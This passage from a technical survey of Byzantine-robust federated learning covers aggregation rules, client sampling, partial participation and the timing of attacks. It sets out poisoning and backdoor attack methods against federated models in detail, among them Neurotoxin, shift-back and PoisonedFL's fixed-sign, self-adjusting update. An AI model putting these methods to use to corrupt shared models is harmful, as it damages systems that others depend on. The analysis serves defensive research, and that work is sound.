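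The test case also shows why no rule can reach κ = 0. Suppose the client that sent −1.9 is honest but has unusual data, and one of the nine that sent +0.1 is malicious. The honest average is now (8 × 0.1 − 1.9)/9 = −0.12. But the server receives the same ten numbers, so a rule that correctly returned +0.1 in the original case also returns +0.1 here, an error of 0.22.

### Why uneven data weakens the guarantee

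The criterion limits the error to a multiple of the honest updates' spread, and uneven data increases that spread. Suppose nine honest clients send evenly spaced values from 0.06 to 0.14, with an average of 0.10, and the attacker sends −1.9. The trimmed mean with F = 1 drops −1.9 and 0.14 and returns 0.095, an error of 0.005. If the honest values instead range from −0.3 to 0.5, their average is still 0.10, but the same attack and rule give 0.05, an error ten times larger.

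The error also persists over a whole training run. Allouah and colleagues measure unevenness by G², an upper limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients. For training in which each client computes its gradient on all its data, they prove that T rounds produce a model satisfying

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H \rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T} .$$

$\mathcal{L}_H$ is the honest clients' average error, and its gradient is zero where no small change to the model would reduce that error. C depends on the starting model and the shape of the error function. Longer training shrinks C/T but doesn't change 4κG². If all clients have the same distribution of data, G is zero and training can succeed despite the attackers. Otherwise some error remains, and no algorithm can guarantee an error of lower order than (F/K)G².

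Allouah and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to client sampling and local training, and find a similar permanent error. More local steps can reduce the part of this error that comes from the noise of training on small batches, but not the part that comes from uneven data.

Krum's original guarantee requires even stricter conditions. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* assumes that all honest clients draw from the same distribution and that their updates lie close to the true gradient. For K = 10, the typical distance must be below about 21% of the gradient's length when F = 1, and below 11% when F = 3. Gradients shrink as the model improves, so this condition eventually fails, and attackers can then use the noise in honest updates to bias Krum's choice of update.

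One remedy is to make the updates more alike before aggregating them. In nearest neighbour mixing, also from *Fixing by Mixing*, the server replaces each update with the average of the K − F updates nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. This changes the guaranteed κ to at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8F}{K-F}(\kappa + 1) .$$

Mixing lowers κ from 6.1 to 0.57 for the modified Krum with K = 100 and F = 1. With K = 10 and F = 1, κ rises slightly from 6.8 to 6.9, so the formula shows no benefit for small samples. Mixing may still help them in practice, since it raised Krum's accuracy under the worst of five attacks from 10% to 70% in a test on handwritten digits with very uneven data and 4 malicious clients out of 17.

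### Honest clients with rare data

A rule that discards outliers will also discard honest clients whose data is unusual. Allouah and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that filtering may remove minority perspectives, and describe a fundamental trade-off between inclusivity and robustness. For a keyboard model, the affected clients might be speakers of a minority dialect, and the model would then never learn their phrases.

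Krum can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In *FedGreed*, Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CIFAR-10 with ten honest clients and very uneven data. Plain averaging reached about 50% accuracy. Krum reached about 20% because it kept only one client's update per round, and that client had seen few of the ten image classes. Multi-Krum, which averaged several updates, also reached about 50%.

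### The conflict with secure aggregation

All the robust rules described so far need each client's update, or at least its size or its distance from the others. Under secure aggregation, the server in the test case receives only the sum, −1.0, so it can't compute a median or a Krum score. If the server instead asks clients to cap their own updates, a malicious client can ignore the request unless the protocol includes a cryptographic check.

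As a compromise, the server could securely add up small groups of updates and apply a robust rule to the group averages. With ten clients in five pairs, four pairs would average +0.1 and the attacker's pair would average −0.9, so the median would still be +0.1. But each malicious client would corrupt the average of its whole pair. Three attackers in separate pairs would control three of the five averages, and therefore the median, whereas the median of ten individual updates can withstand four attackers. The server would also learn more than from a single sum over all clients.

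Krum needs only the distances between updates, so a cryptographic protocol could in principle reveal those distances and keep the updates hidden. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) is a secure aggregation scheme designed to resist malicious clients, and *Giskard* (2026) aims for robust and private aggregation in large decentralised systems. Any method that uses the distance between every pair of updates is hard to scale, because 10 clients form 45 pairs and 1,000 clients form 499,500.

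### Judging models by their loss on trusted data

Rules that only compare updates with each other fail when malicious clients are in the majority, because nothing in the updates shows which group is honest. Trusted data can provide that information. FLTrust uses it to check the direction of each update, and two rules from 2025 use it to measure how well each client's model performs.

In loss-based clustering, the server computes each returned model's loss, a measure of its error, on the trusted data. It then divides the losses into a low and a high group, using the lowest and highest losses as starting points, and averages the models in the low group. Kritharakis and colleagues tested this with evenly distributed data and ten clients, five of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 65% under three kinds of attack, compared with 67% without an attack.

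Multi-Krum did as well as clustering in most of these tests, but on Fashion-MNIST its accuracy fell to 43% when the malicious clients flipped their labels, while clustering kept 89%. Flipped labels made the five malicious updates resemble each other, and Krum favors updates that are similar to others. Clustering normally produces two groups even when every client is honest, so it discards some good models. This lowered accuracy very little here, but the clients all had similar data.

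FedGreed, by an overlapping team, decides how many models to keep by trial. The server ranks the returned models by their loss on the trusted data and starts with the best one. It adds the next best to the average, checks whether the loss falls, and continues until an addition no longer helps. Writing $x_{(i)}$ for the model with the i-th lowest loss, the candidates are

$$\frac{1}{j}\sum_{i=1}^{j} x_{(i)}, \qquad j = 1, 2, \ldots$$

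The operator doesn't need to set F. If the trusted data favours a positive change in the test case, FedGreed starts with an update of +0.1 and stops there, because adding an identical one doesn't reduce the loss. The chosen model always does at least as well on the trusted data as the best single honest model, so in principle one honest client per round is enough. Kritharakis and colleagues also say that the method's error is bounded in theory, but they leave out the proof.

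The FedGreed paper reports that its method works with up to 80% malicious clients, and in its experiments this held when the data was mildly uneven, at least on the easier tasks. With eight of ten clients malicious, FedGreed averaged about 97% accuracy on handwritten digits, whether the attackers flipped labels or added random noise to their updates. When the data was very uneven, accuracy fell to 68% with flipped labels and 14% with noise, where guessing would give 10%.

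Even three malicious clients out of ten could defeat FedGreed. With very uneven data and added noise, it reached only 19% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 80% for Multi-Krum. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that an honest client with very skewed data may produce a model that improves little on the trusted data, so its loss can be close to an attacker's. They call the vulnerability rare, but very uneven data is common in federated learning.

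The comparisons with older rules at high shares of malicious clients are also less informative than they look, because the older rules faced far more attackers than they are designed to handle. Krum with K = 10 and F = 8 has 10 − 8 − 2 = 0 neighbours to compare, and the trimmed mean dropped only two values at each end while facing up to eight attackers. FedGreed had half of each dataset's test images as trusted data. This gave it 5,000 images covering all ten classes, about as many as an average client had for training. A real server may have much less.

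Neither paper tested backdoors, which are a particular concern for rules of this kind because a model with a well-made backdoor performs normally on ordinary inputs. It can therefore have a low loss on the trusted data and pass the check. Both rules also conflict with secure aggregation, because they examine each client's model separately.

All ten clients took part in every round of both sets of experiments, and both papers leave partial participation to future work. If the server sampled clients instead, some samples might contain no honest client. Kritharakis and colleagues suggest that the server could then train a model on its own trusted data and treat it as an honest client's model.

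## How many malicious clients does a random draw bring in?

How often a random sample contains too many malicious clients can be calculated exactly. The server draws K of the N clients without replacement, and every possible sample is equally likely. A sample with exactly x malicious clients combines x of the M malicious clients with K − x of the N − M honest ones. Counting these combinations and dividing by the number of all possible samples gives the hypergeometric distribution:

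$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{K-x}}{\binom{N}{K}} .$$

X is the number of malicious clients in the sample, and $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose b things from a. On average, X equals KM/N.

If a server randomly draws ten clients per round from a federation of 1,000, ten of which are malicious, the average sample contains 0.1 malicious clients. The chance of drawing none is 990/1000 × 989/999 × … × 981/991, or 90.4%, so at least one attacker takes part in about 9.6% of rounds. Over 500 rounds, that is about 48 rounds with an attacker, more than enough for an attack on a plain average. But only 0.4% of rounds include two or more attackers, and the chance that any of the 500 rounds includes five or more is about four in a million, so a median would be safe here.

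A larger random sample is more likely to include a malicious client. In an example from *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), five of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 20. The sample includes at least one malicious client about 68% of the time, but even if all five are drawn, they make up only a quarter of it.

The picture changes when malicious clients are common. Suppose 30 of 150 clients are malicious and the server again draws ten. The average sample contains two attackers, but five or more turn up in 2.8% of rounds, and no rule that only compares updates can cope with five out of ten. Most rules reach their limit sooner:

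| Rule | Largest F for K = 10 | Rounds with more than F malicious clients | Expected number in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan; Multi-Krum with m = 5 | 1 | 63% | 316 |
| Krum | 3 | 11% | 57 |
| Coordinate-wise median; trimmed mean | 4 | 2.8% | 14 |

These percentages depend on the share of malicious clients and the sample size, and hardly at all on the size of the federation. If 200,000 of a million clients were malicious, a sample of ten would contain five or more of them in 3.3% of rounds. A sample of nine would be safer, with five or more in 2.0% of rounds. The median tolerates four malicious updates in either case, so the tenth client only adds another chance of drawing a fifth attacker.

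### From one round to a whole training run

If a bad round has probability P and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one in T rounds is

$$1 - (1 - P)^T .$$

With P = 2.8% and T = 500, the chance of having no bad rounds is less than one in a million. Although 120 of the 150 clients are honest, a robust rule's guarantee does not hold in a bad round.

The chance of a bad round is very sensitive to how many malicious clients the defence can tolerate. *FedVal* (2023) considers samples of 30 clients when 10% of all clients are malicious, and a defence that works as long as no more than 40% of the sample is malicious. Since 40% of 30 is 12, a bad round needs at least 13 malicious clients, but the paper's calculation counts any round with nine or more. The chance of at least one bad round in 500 is about 64% with a threshold of nine, compared with about 0.1% with a threshold of 13.

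A bad round doesn't always ruin the model. In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) distinguish between violating a rule's conditions and actually failing to learn, which also depends on the attack, the honest updates and the state of the model. Five attackers drawn together by chance may not know that they have a majority, or may send updates that do little damage. The calculation gives the number of rounds without protection but doesn't measure the harm done in them.

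Maric and Abbas focus mainly on networks that include satellites and aircraft, where clients come and go. They call a round "thin" if few clients take part. The malicious share of a sample has a variance of roughly q(1 − q)/K, where q = M/N, so it varies more when the sample is small. Dropouts can produce thin rounds in ordinary federations too. If a server selects ten clients, four of them malicious, and two honest phones lose their connection, the attackers send half of the remaining eight updates. Maric and Abbas recommend that the server set a minimum number of participants and, if fewer take part, skip the round or wait for more updates.

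Unequal availability can also raise the malicious share. If malicious clients are available with probability $a_M$ and honest ones with probability $a_H$, the expected malicious share among participants is approximately

$$\frac{M a_M}{M a_M + (N-M)\,a_H} .$$

If 20% of clients are malicious and they are online twice as often as honest ones, they make up a third of the available clients. A random sample of ten from a large federation would then contain five or more attackers in 21% of rounds, compared with 3.3% if all clients were online equally often. Availability can also be correlated over time, as when the same satellites are in view for several rounds, so the formula for T independent rounds no longer applies.

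### How large must the sample be?

Allouah and colleagues turned the problem around in their 2024 paper and asked how many clients a server must sample to avoid bad rounds altogether. They analyse FedRo, which is FedAvg with a robust rule in place of the average. Their guarantee requires that

$$X_t \le F \quad \text{for every round } t = 1, \ldots, T ,$$

where $X_t$ is the number of malicious clients in round t. This is demanding for small samples. With K = 1, all T draws must be honest, which has probability (1 − M/N)^T. With 1% malicious clients and 500 rounds, that is 0.7%.

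For larger samples, Allouah and colleagues use a Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the probability that a random count is far above its average. The chance that malicious clients make up a share F/K of the sample, when their share of the population is only M/N, is at most

$$e^{-K\,D(F/K,\;M/N)}, \qquad D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta} .$$

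D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as they move apart. The chance of a bad round somewhere in training is at most T times the chance in a single round. If the operator accepts a failure probability ε, it is therefore enough that

$$K \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(T/\varepsilon)}{D(F/K,\;M/N)} ,$$

or that the server samples everyone. F/K must lie between M/N and one half.

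Since K appears on both sides, Allouah and colleagues also give a sample size that always leaves room for a suitable F:

$$K_{\text{th}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\varepsilon)}{D(1/2,\;M/N)} \right\rceil + 2 .$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. For 10% malicious clients, 500 rounds and a 99% chance of success, ln(4 × 500/0.01) is 12.21 and D(1/2, 0.1) is 0.511. Their ratio is 23.9, which rounds up to 24, and adding 2 gives the 26 clients the server needs. For 20% malicious clients, D falls to 0.223 and the server needs 57. Longer training requires few extra clients because T appears inside a logarithm. Training for 5,000 rounds would raise the 57 to 68.

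A larger sample also allows a smaller F/K, which lowers the error that remains after long training, though never below the order of M/N. Allouah and colleagues therefore derive a second threshold, beyond which F/K is within a constant factor of M/N:

$$K_{\text{opt}} = \left\lceil \max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2 - M/N)^2},\; \frac{3}{M/N}\right\} \ln\frac{4T}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil + 2 .$$

The two formulas give these values for 500 rounds and a 99% chance of success. If a value exceeds N, the server samples all clients.

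| Malicious share M/N | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3,664 |
| 5% | 17 | 735 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

The second threshold is highest for rare attackers because F/K then has to come down to a very small number.

Allouah and colleagues describe the effect as diminishing returns. In a very large federation with 20% malicious clients, their condition requires F = 28 for a sample of 57, F = 65 for 186 and F = 261 for 1,000. The lowest κ that any rule can guarantee, F/(K − 2F), falls from 28 to 1.2 and then to 0.55. Increasing the sample from 57 to 186, the second threshold, brings most of the benefit, but increasing it to 1,000 still halves κ. Constant factors of this size don't affect whether a result is "order-optimal".

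They also prove a lower bound. In a sufficiently large federation, a server cannot reach the desired probability of success if

$$K < \frac{\ln(T/3\varepsilon)}{D(1/2,\;M/N) + 2} - 1 .$$

This lower bound has the same logarithmic dependence on T and ε as the first threshold, but their values are far apart. For 20% malicious clients, 500 rounds and a 99% target, the lower bound only rules out samples of three or fewer, while the sufficient size is 57.

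### What happened in the experiments

Allouah and colleagues looked for the threshold in practice by training a small image classifier on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided unevenly among its writers. Thirty of the 150 clients were malicious, and the server drew between 1 and 56 clients in each of 500 rounds. It combined their updates using nearest neighbour mixing and a trimmed mean. Training failed when the server drew fewer than about 30 clients, roughly half the 57 that the formula requires.

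This experiment tests the random draw more than the aggregation rule. When a draw included at most F malicious clients, they reversed the signs of their updates. When it included more, the researchers assumed that the attackers had taken control and set every parameter of the global model to zero. A real attacker with five of ten selected clients may not be able to do that much damage against a trimmed mean.

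The hypergeometric distribution explains most of the gap between 30 and 57. For this federation, the smallest sample with a 99% chance of keeping attackers below half in all 500 rounds is 29. For a very large federation with the same 20% share, it would be 39. The smaller federation needs a smaller sample because each malicious client the server draws leaves fewer to be drawn in the same round. The formula does not account for this. The remaining difference between 39 and 57 comes from the Chernoff bound and the extra terms that make the formula hold in every case. At K = 57, attackers would make up half of a sample only if it included 29 of the 30 malicious clients, and the chance of that happening in 500 rounds is below one in a billion.

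An operator who knows N and has a reasonable upper limit on M can therefore calculate the exact probability and save almost half the traffic. The formula is still useful for proofs and as a quick, safe estimate.

The failure below 30 clients agrees much better with the exact calculation than with the lower bound. By that calculation, the chance of at least one round above F was about 61% with 21 clients, 6% with 26 and 2% with 31, the sizes that Allouah and colleagues tested. They present the failure as support for their lower bound, but here that bound rules out only samples of up to three clients.

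In a second set of experiments, they followed their own advice. With 15 of 150 clients malicious, the server drew 26 clients and set F = 11 for 500 rounds on FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, whose images they divided evenly, it drew 29 and set F = 13 for 1,500 rounds. The malicious clients used four attacks:

- Sign flipping reverses the update.
- Fall of Empires sends a vector that points against the honest average.
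- A Little Is Enough, or ALIE, adds a shift small enough to hide within the normal spread of honest updates.
- Mimic copies one honest client, so that its data counts for too much.

They then varied the number of local training steps from 5 to 35 and found that more steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. The FEMNIST runs in this test had 30 malicious clients but still drew only 26 clients per round, fewer than both the number the formula requires and the threshold observed earlier. Training still worked in these runs, which is consistent with Maric and Abbas's warning that violating the condition does not necessarily mean the model fails.

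### Limiting the damage of a bad round

If a server can't sample many clients per round, its training method has to tolerate rounds in which most of the sampled clients are malicious. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, proposed the first method proven to do so, even if the server samples a single client and that client is malicious. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024.

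In their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, the server keeps a running estimate g of the gradient and moves the model against it. In an ordinary round, each sampled client computes how much its gradient changed between the previous model and the current one, and sends only this difference. The server caps each difference at the length

$$\lambda_{t+1} = 2L\,\lVert w_{t+1} - w_t \rVert ,$$

combines the capped differences with a robust rule, and adds the result to g. L is the fastest rate at which a client's gradient can change as the model moves. If L is 1 and the model has just moved by 0.01, no client can contribute a difference longer than 0.02. An honest difference is at most 0.01 long, so the cap leaves it intact, at least when clients don't also compress their updates. Ten malicious clients out of ten can still push g in the wrong direction, but only slightly. As training settles down and the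 model moves less, the cap tightens.

Small errors in g could still add up over many rounds. With a small probability p, the server therefore instead draws a larger sample, asks for gradients on all of each client's data and replaces g completely. These rounds have no cap, so the attackers in the sample must not exceed the rule's limit.

Allouah and colleagues object that the analysis relies on all clients taking part with probability p. The requirement is actually somewhat weaker, because the larger sample only has to be big enough that all M malicious clients together would stay within the share the rule tolerates. For M = 30 and a rule that tolerates 40%, the sample must include 75 of 150 clients. That may be feasible for a group of companies, but if 200,000 of a million phones were malicious, the server would need half a million phones at once under the same rule.

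Their second objection concerns accuracy. For uneven data, Malinovsky and colleagues' bound includes an error that never goes away and is proportional to G²/p, whereas the best possible bound has no factor 1/p. To keep the amount of computation comparable with ordinary training, p has to be about the batch size divided by the number of examples a client holds. With 600 examples and batches of 32, p is about 0.05, which makes the error term 19 times as large. With batches of one example, it is 600 times as large. The proof also requires smaller steps when p is small, so training takes longer.

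Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method against an attack designed for random sampling, called shift-back. Malicious clients behave honestly until they have a majority in the sample, then send the update that would return the model to its starting point. In the simplest test, 15 honest and 5 malicious clients all held the same data for a linear classifier, and the server drew four per round. A random draw gives the attackers at least three of the four places in 3.2% of rounds. Training converged to the correct solution with the cap, but without it the model never got away from its starting point.

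They then trained neural networks on handwritten digits, with uneven data and 5 of 20 clients malicious. The full method works poorly for neural networks, so they used a simpler version that caps the difference between each client's gradient estimate and the server's previous estimate. Their proof doesn't cover this version. Without the cap, none of the robust rules withstood shift-back. Under the other attacks, the cap did no harm.

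### Keeping the absent clients in the calculation

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025; published at ICML 2026) avoids malicious majorities by applying the rule to vectors from all N clients in every round. The server stores each client's latest momentum, a running average of its gradients, and uses the stored value when the client isn't in the sample. If 5 of 25 clients are malicious, the rule's input always contains 5 malicious vectors out of 25, even in a round when only malicious clients send new ones.

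Old values become less accurate as the model changes, so their algorithm, DeMoA, lets them fade. Write $m_i$ for the stored momentum of client i, π for each client's chance of selection, and α for the weight of a new gradient. In each round,

$$m_i \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha\pi)\,m_i + \begin{cases}\alpha \times \text{new gradient} & \text{if client } i \text{ is in the sample,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

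Multiplying by 1 − απ in both cases gives the usual running average in expectation, with less random variation than updating the momentum only when the server selects the client.

Otsuka and colleagues compared DeMoA with FedAvg, FedAvg with momentum, and the simplified capping method from Malinovsky and colleagues, all using robust rules. They tested five kinds of attack with 25 clients, five of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, each client had a 10% chance of selection. Malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds at that rate, and both versions of FedAvg collapsed within the first pass through the data. On handwritten digits with a 50% chance of selection, a malicious majority occurs only about once in 2,200 rounds, but both versions still collapsed by the fourth pass. DeMoA reached the highest final accuracy in most settings, though it did poorly with some robust rules. The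 capping method was usually stable but less accurate, and it sometimes failed badly when the data was uneven.

Otsuka and colleagues' proof covers a far smaller share of malicious clients than their experiments. In their illustration, the limit is 1/(600(1 − π)), which is 0.19% for π = 0.1, about a hundredth of the 20% they tested. A single malicious client among 25 is already 4%. They call the condition mild because the limit doesn't shrink to zero as participation falls, but in practice the evidence for DeMoA's robustness comes from the experiments. None of those used an attack built specifically to exploit stored momentum, which they leave to future work.

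Such an attack is easy to imagine, because a malicious client's vector now stays in the calculation after the round in which the client sent it. Until the vector fades, the client has some influence without being selected again. With 20% malicious clients and a good rule, this may be worth accepting to avoid ever facing a malicious majority.

The method also needs a server that can identify its clients, store a vector for each and draw each one regularly. For a million clients and a model of ten million parameters, the stored vectors would need about 40 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. If the server drew 1,000 clients per round, each client would return on average once in 1,000 rounds, and its stored momentum would be largely out of date for the current model. Allouah and colleagues had already given this as a reason not to rely on earlier gradients in large federations.

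Servers with trusted data have another option that needs no memory of absent clients. *Bant* (2025) extends a method based on trust scores to rounds in which only some clients take part. The server looks for the weights on the received updates that give the next model the lowest error on a trial function the server can evaluate. One good honest update can then outweigh nine malicious ones. But the weights must add up to one, so if every client in the sample is malicious, the server still has to apply a combination of malicious updates.

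## How often, and when, must an attacker be chosen?

When the server selects a malicious client, that client's update changes the global model. In later rounds, honest clients train the model on correct data and gradually undo the attack. The attack's success therefore depends on how often the server selects malicious clients, how many rounds pass between those selections, and whether any occur near the end of training.

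A simplified example shows why spacing matters. Suppose each appearance shifts one parameter by 1 unit, and each round of honest training leaves a share ρ of the accumulated shift in place. If the attacker appears every f rounds for a long time, the shift that remains just before each new appearance is

$$\frac{\rho^f}{1-\rho^f} .$$

With ρ = 0.95, so that honest clients remove 5% of the shift per round, the values are:

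| Attacker appears every | Shift just after an appearance | Shift just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| round | 20 | 19 |
| 10 rounds | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 rounds | 1.006 | 0.006 |

An attacker chosen in every round builds up a shift 20 times as large as a single push, but one chosen every 100 rounds starts almost from nothing each time.

### Regular and random appearances

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model replacement attack could plant a backdoor when the attacker was chosen only once, but the backdoor then faded. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues studied attackers chosen repeatedly in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They trained a small network on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to misread certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike in earlier tests, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s,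 so their training worked directly against the backdoor.

They compared two ways for the attacker to appear. In one, the server drew clients at random, so the number of attackers varied from round to round. In the other, exactly one attacker appeared every f rounds, with f = N/(MK) to keep the average frequency the same. This meant one attacker every round if 3.3% of clients were malicious, and one every ten rounds if 0.33% were.

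Both patterns gave similar results, though regular appearances worked slightly better, probably because random selection wastes some of the attacker's places. With 113 malicious clients, a sample of 30 clients contains one attacker on average, but about 36% of samples contain none and 26% contain two or more. Attackers in the same round split a single malicious update between them, so the extra ones add little. With 11 malicious clients, about one in twenty gaps between appearances lasts at least 30 rounds, which gives honest clients time to repair the model.

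The backdoor became much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. It also became harder to plant when the attacker targeted the handwriting of more people. Sun and colleagues say this is because the model has to fit more exceptions and more honest clients have data that contradicts them.

Capping the size of updates reduces what attackers gain each time they are chosen. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. When the server capped updates at 3, the backdoor largely failed even with an attacker in every round, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. A cap of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little random noise to the model helped. The attackers in these tests knew the cap and stayed within it, but they planned each round separately. Sun and colleagues suggested that an attacker who expects to be chosen again could find a better strategy.

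### Early and late poisoning

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested when an attack does the most damage. They divided images evenly among 50 participants, five of them malicious, and drew five participants in each of 200 rounds. The malicious participants only changed labels, for example by marking all their pictures of dogs as cats. The main measure was recall, which in this example is the share of dog pictures that the global model still recognised as dogs.

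When the attackers took part only before round 75, recall dropped during those rounds but usually recovered soon after they left. In a few runs on CIFAR-10, recovery took another 50 to 100 rounds. The final models were about as good as models trained without an attack.

When the attackers took part only from round 75 onwards, recall swung sharply from one round to the next. If a sample contained three or four more malicious participants than the one before, recall could fall by 40 to 60 percentage points. It recovered by similar amounts when their number dropped again. The quality of the finished model therefore depended largely on who happened to be in the last few samples:

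| True class → false label | Final recall, attacker in last round | Final recall, no attacker in last round |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Automobile → truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Dog → cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Trouser → dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Coat → shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

If clients were drawn uniformly at random, the last sample would include at least one of the five attackers 42% of the time. An operator can reduce this risk by comparing several late versions of the model on test data before choosing one to release. This can reveal a loss of recall, but not a backdoor that ordinary test data doesn't trigger.

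Tolpegin and colleagues also tested attackers who are available more often than honest participants, for example because they keep their devices charging and online during the day, when most phones are in use. They modelled this by giving each place in the sample a 60 to 90% chance of going to a malicious participant. When at least 10% of participants were malicious, the attack could lower recall by more than 20 percentage points, and the damage grew with availability. When fewer were malicious, availability made little difference because there weren't enough of them to fill the places.

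These availability figures are extreme. Five attackers among 50 participants would normally fill 10% of the places. To fill 60%, they would have to be online about 13.5 times as often as honest participants, and to fill 90%, 81 times as often. Even if the attackers' phones were always online, honest phones would have to be available for less than two hours a day in the first case and about 18 minutes in the second. The attackers also held a majority of the average sample at every level tested, so the experiment gives little evidence about attackers with a modest advantage.

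### Why some changes last

Label flipping faded within a few rounds in these experiments, but other attacks last much longer. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes that how long an attack lasts depends on how strongly honest training reacts to the attacker's change.

They define the attack's effect, $\delta_t$, as the difference between the parameters the model would have had without the attack and those it actually has. For rounds without malicious clients, and with equally weighted clients, they estimate it as

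$$\hat\delta_t = \left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in S_t}\;\prod_{s}\big(I - \eta\,H_{i,s}\big)\right]\hat\delta_{t-1} .$$

The product runs over the local training steps s, I is the identity matrix, and η here is the clients' learning rate. $H_{i,s}$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how client i's gradient changes with the parameters. For a single parameter, H is a number h, the curvature of the client's error, and each local step multiplies the attacker's shift by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.01, h = 1 and five local steps, 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of the shift remains after a round, as in the example at the start of this section.

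If h is zero, all of the shift remains. The honest clients' error is flat in that direction, so the attacker's change doesn't affect their gradients and their training doesn't correct it. A model with many parameters has many such directions. Sun, Li and colleagues found that more than 60% of the Hessian's entries were zero in most training steps, and that the effects of successful attacks lay almost entirely in flat directions. They could also strengthen an attack by steering it into those directions.

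This explains why a single round with too many attackers can affect the model long afterwards. In one of their tests on Fashion-MNIST, the server drew ten of 100 clients per round, and between one and five of the ten were malicious in the rounds under attack. The attackers wanted the model to mislabel particular images. The two robust rules, the median and the trimmed mean, became far less effective when five of the ten were malicious, and the model kept mislabeling the images through later rounds without any attackers. The rules could not correct this because every update in those later rounds was honest.

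These results probably differ from Tolpegin and colleagues' because the attacks had different targets. Every honest client in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments had correctly labelled pictures of the attacked class, so mislabelling the whole class greatly increased the honest clients' error and produced strong corrections. Mislabelling a few particular images affects that error much less. The same is true of the rare inputs that Wang and colleagues used for backdoors, because hardly any honest client has them.

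*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses a related idea to make backdoors last longer. The attack concentrates on parameters that change little during training, which honest clients are less likely to overwrite. It requires only a one-line change to existing attacks. In tests on ten language and image tasks, it could double the durability of the best earlier backdoors. An attacker whose backdoor lasts twice as long could maintain it while being chosen roughly half as often.

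FL-WBC is a defence that honest clients run. After each local step, the client looks for parameters whose change differs little from their change in the previous step, a sign that the error is nearly flat there. It then adds random noise to those parameters, which disturbs any malicious shift hidden in them. In Sun, Li and colleagues' experiments on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, this removed most of an attack's effect within one round when data was evenly distributed and within five when it was uneven, with almost no loss of accuracy. The server can't do this alone because it doesn't see the clients' Hessians. The operator would need to build the defence into every client's training software, although it doesn't matter if malicious clients switch it off.

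### Pushing in the same direction every time

Attackers who expect to be chosen repeatedly can also make their updates reinforce each other across rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that earlier untargeted attacks often fail to do this because they compute the most harmful update separately in each round, and the result keeps changing. Under one older attack on a model for handwritten digits, more than 35% of the parameters in the malicious update changed sign from one round to the next. Under another, the share was about 10% in the first 1,000 rounds, when the attack did serious damage, but it later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

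Such reversals waste most of the attacker's effort. Suppose an attacker pushes a parameter by 1 unit in each of 100 rounds. The pushes add up to 100 units if they all go in the same direction, but typically only about 12 if each has a 40% chance of reversing the direction of the last.

Xie and colleagues' attack, PoisonedFL, therefore fixes the direction in advance. The attacker randomly assigns +1 or −1 to every parameter and keeps this list of signs, s, for the whole of training. In round t, each malicious client sends

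$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = c_t\,\lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert\; v_t \odot s .$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists parameter by parameter. The middle factor matches the update's length to that of the global model's last change. The vector $v_t$ has length one and sets the relative size of the change to each parameter. To imitate honest updates, the attacker estimates these proportions by subtracting its own previous update, suitably scaled, from the model's last change. The attacker doesn't need to choose the direction carefully, because moving a trained model far enough in a random direction ruins its accuracy.

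The remaining factor, $c_t$, controls how aggressive the attack is. The attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses, so it checks whether its updates are affecting the model. It compares the signs of the model's total change over the last 50 rounds with $s$. If the server had filtered out all the malicious updates, the signs would match for about half of the parameters by chance. In a model with 10,000 parameters, about 5,117 or more would match by chance only 1% of the time. If there are fewer matches than that, the attacker concludes that the defence may be working and reduces $c_t$ by 30%. The factor starts at 8 and never goes below 0.5.

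In the main experiments, 240 fake clients joined 1,200 genuine ones, and the server drew 10% of all clients in each of 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. The average sample of 144 therefore contained 24 malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the global model's error rates were as follows, where random guessing gives 90%:

| Defence | No attack | Strongest of seven older attacks | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 35% | 45% | 90% |
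| Coordinate-wise median | 34% | 61% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 35% | 68% | 90% |
| Size limit | 35% | 90% | 90% |
| FLTrust | 35% | 47% | 89% |
| FLAME | 38% | 43% | 80% |

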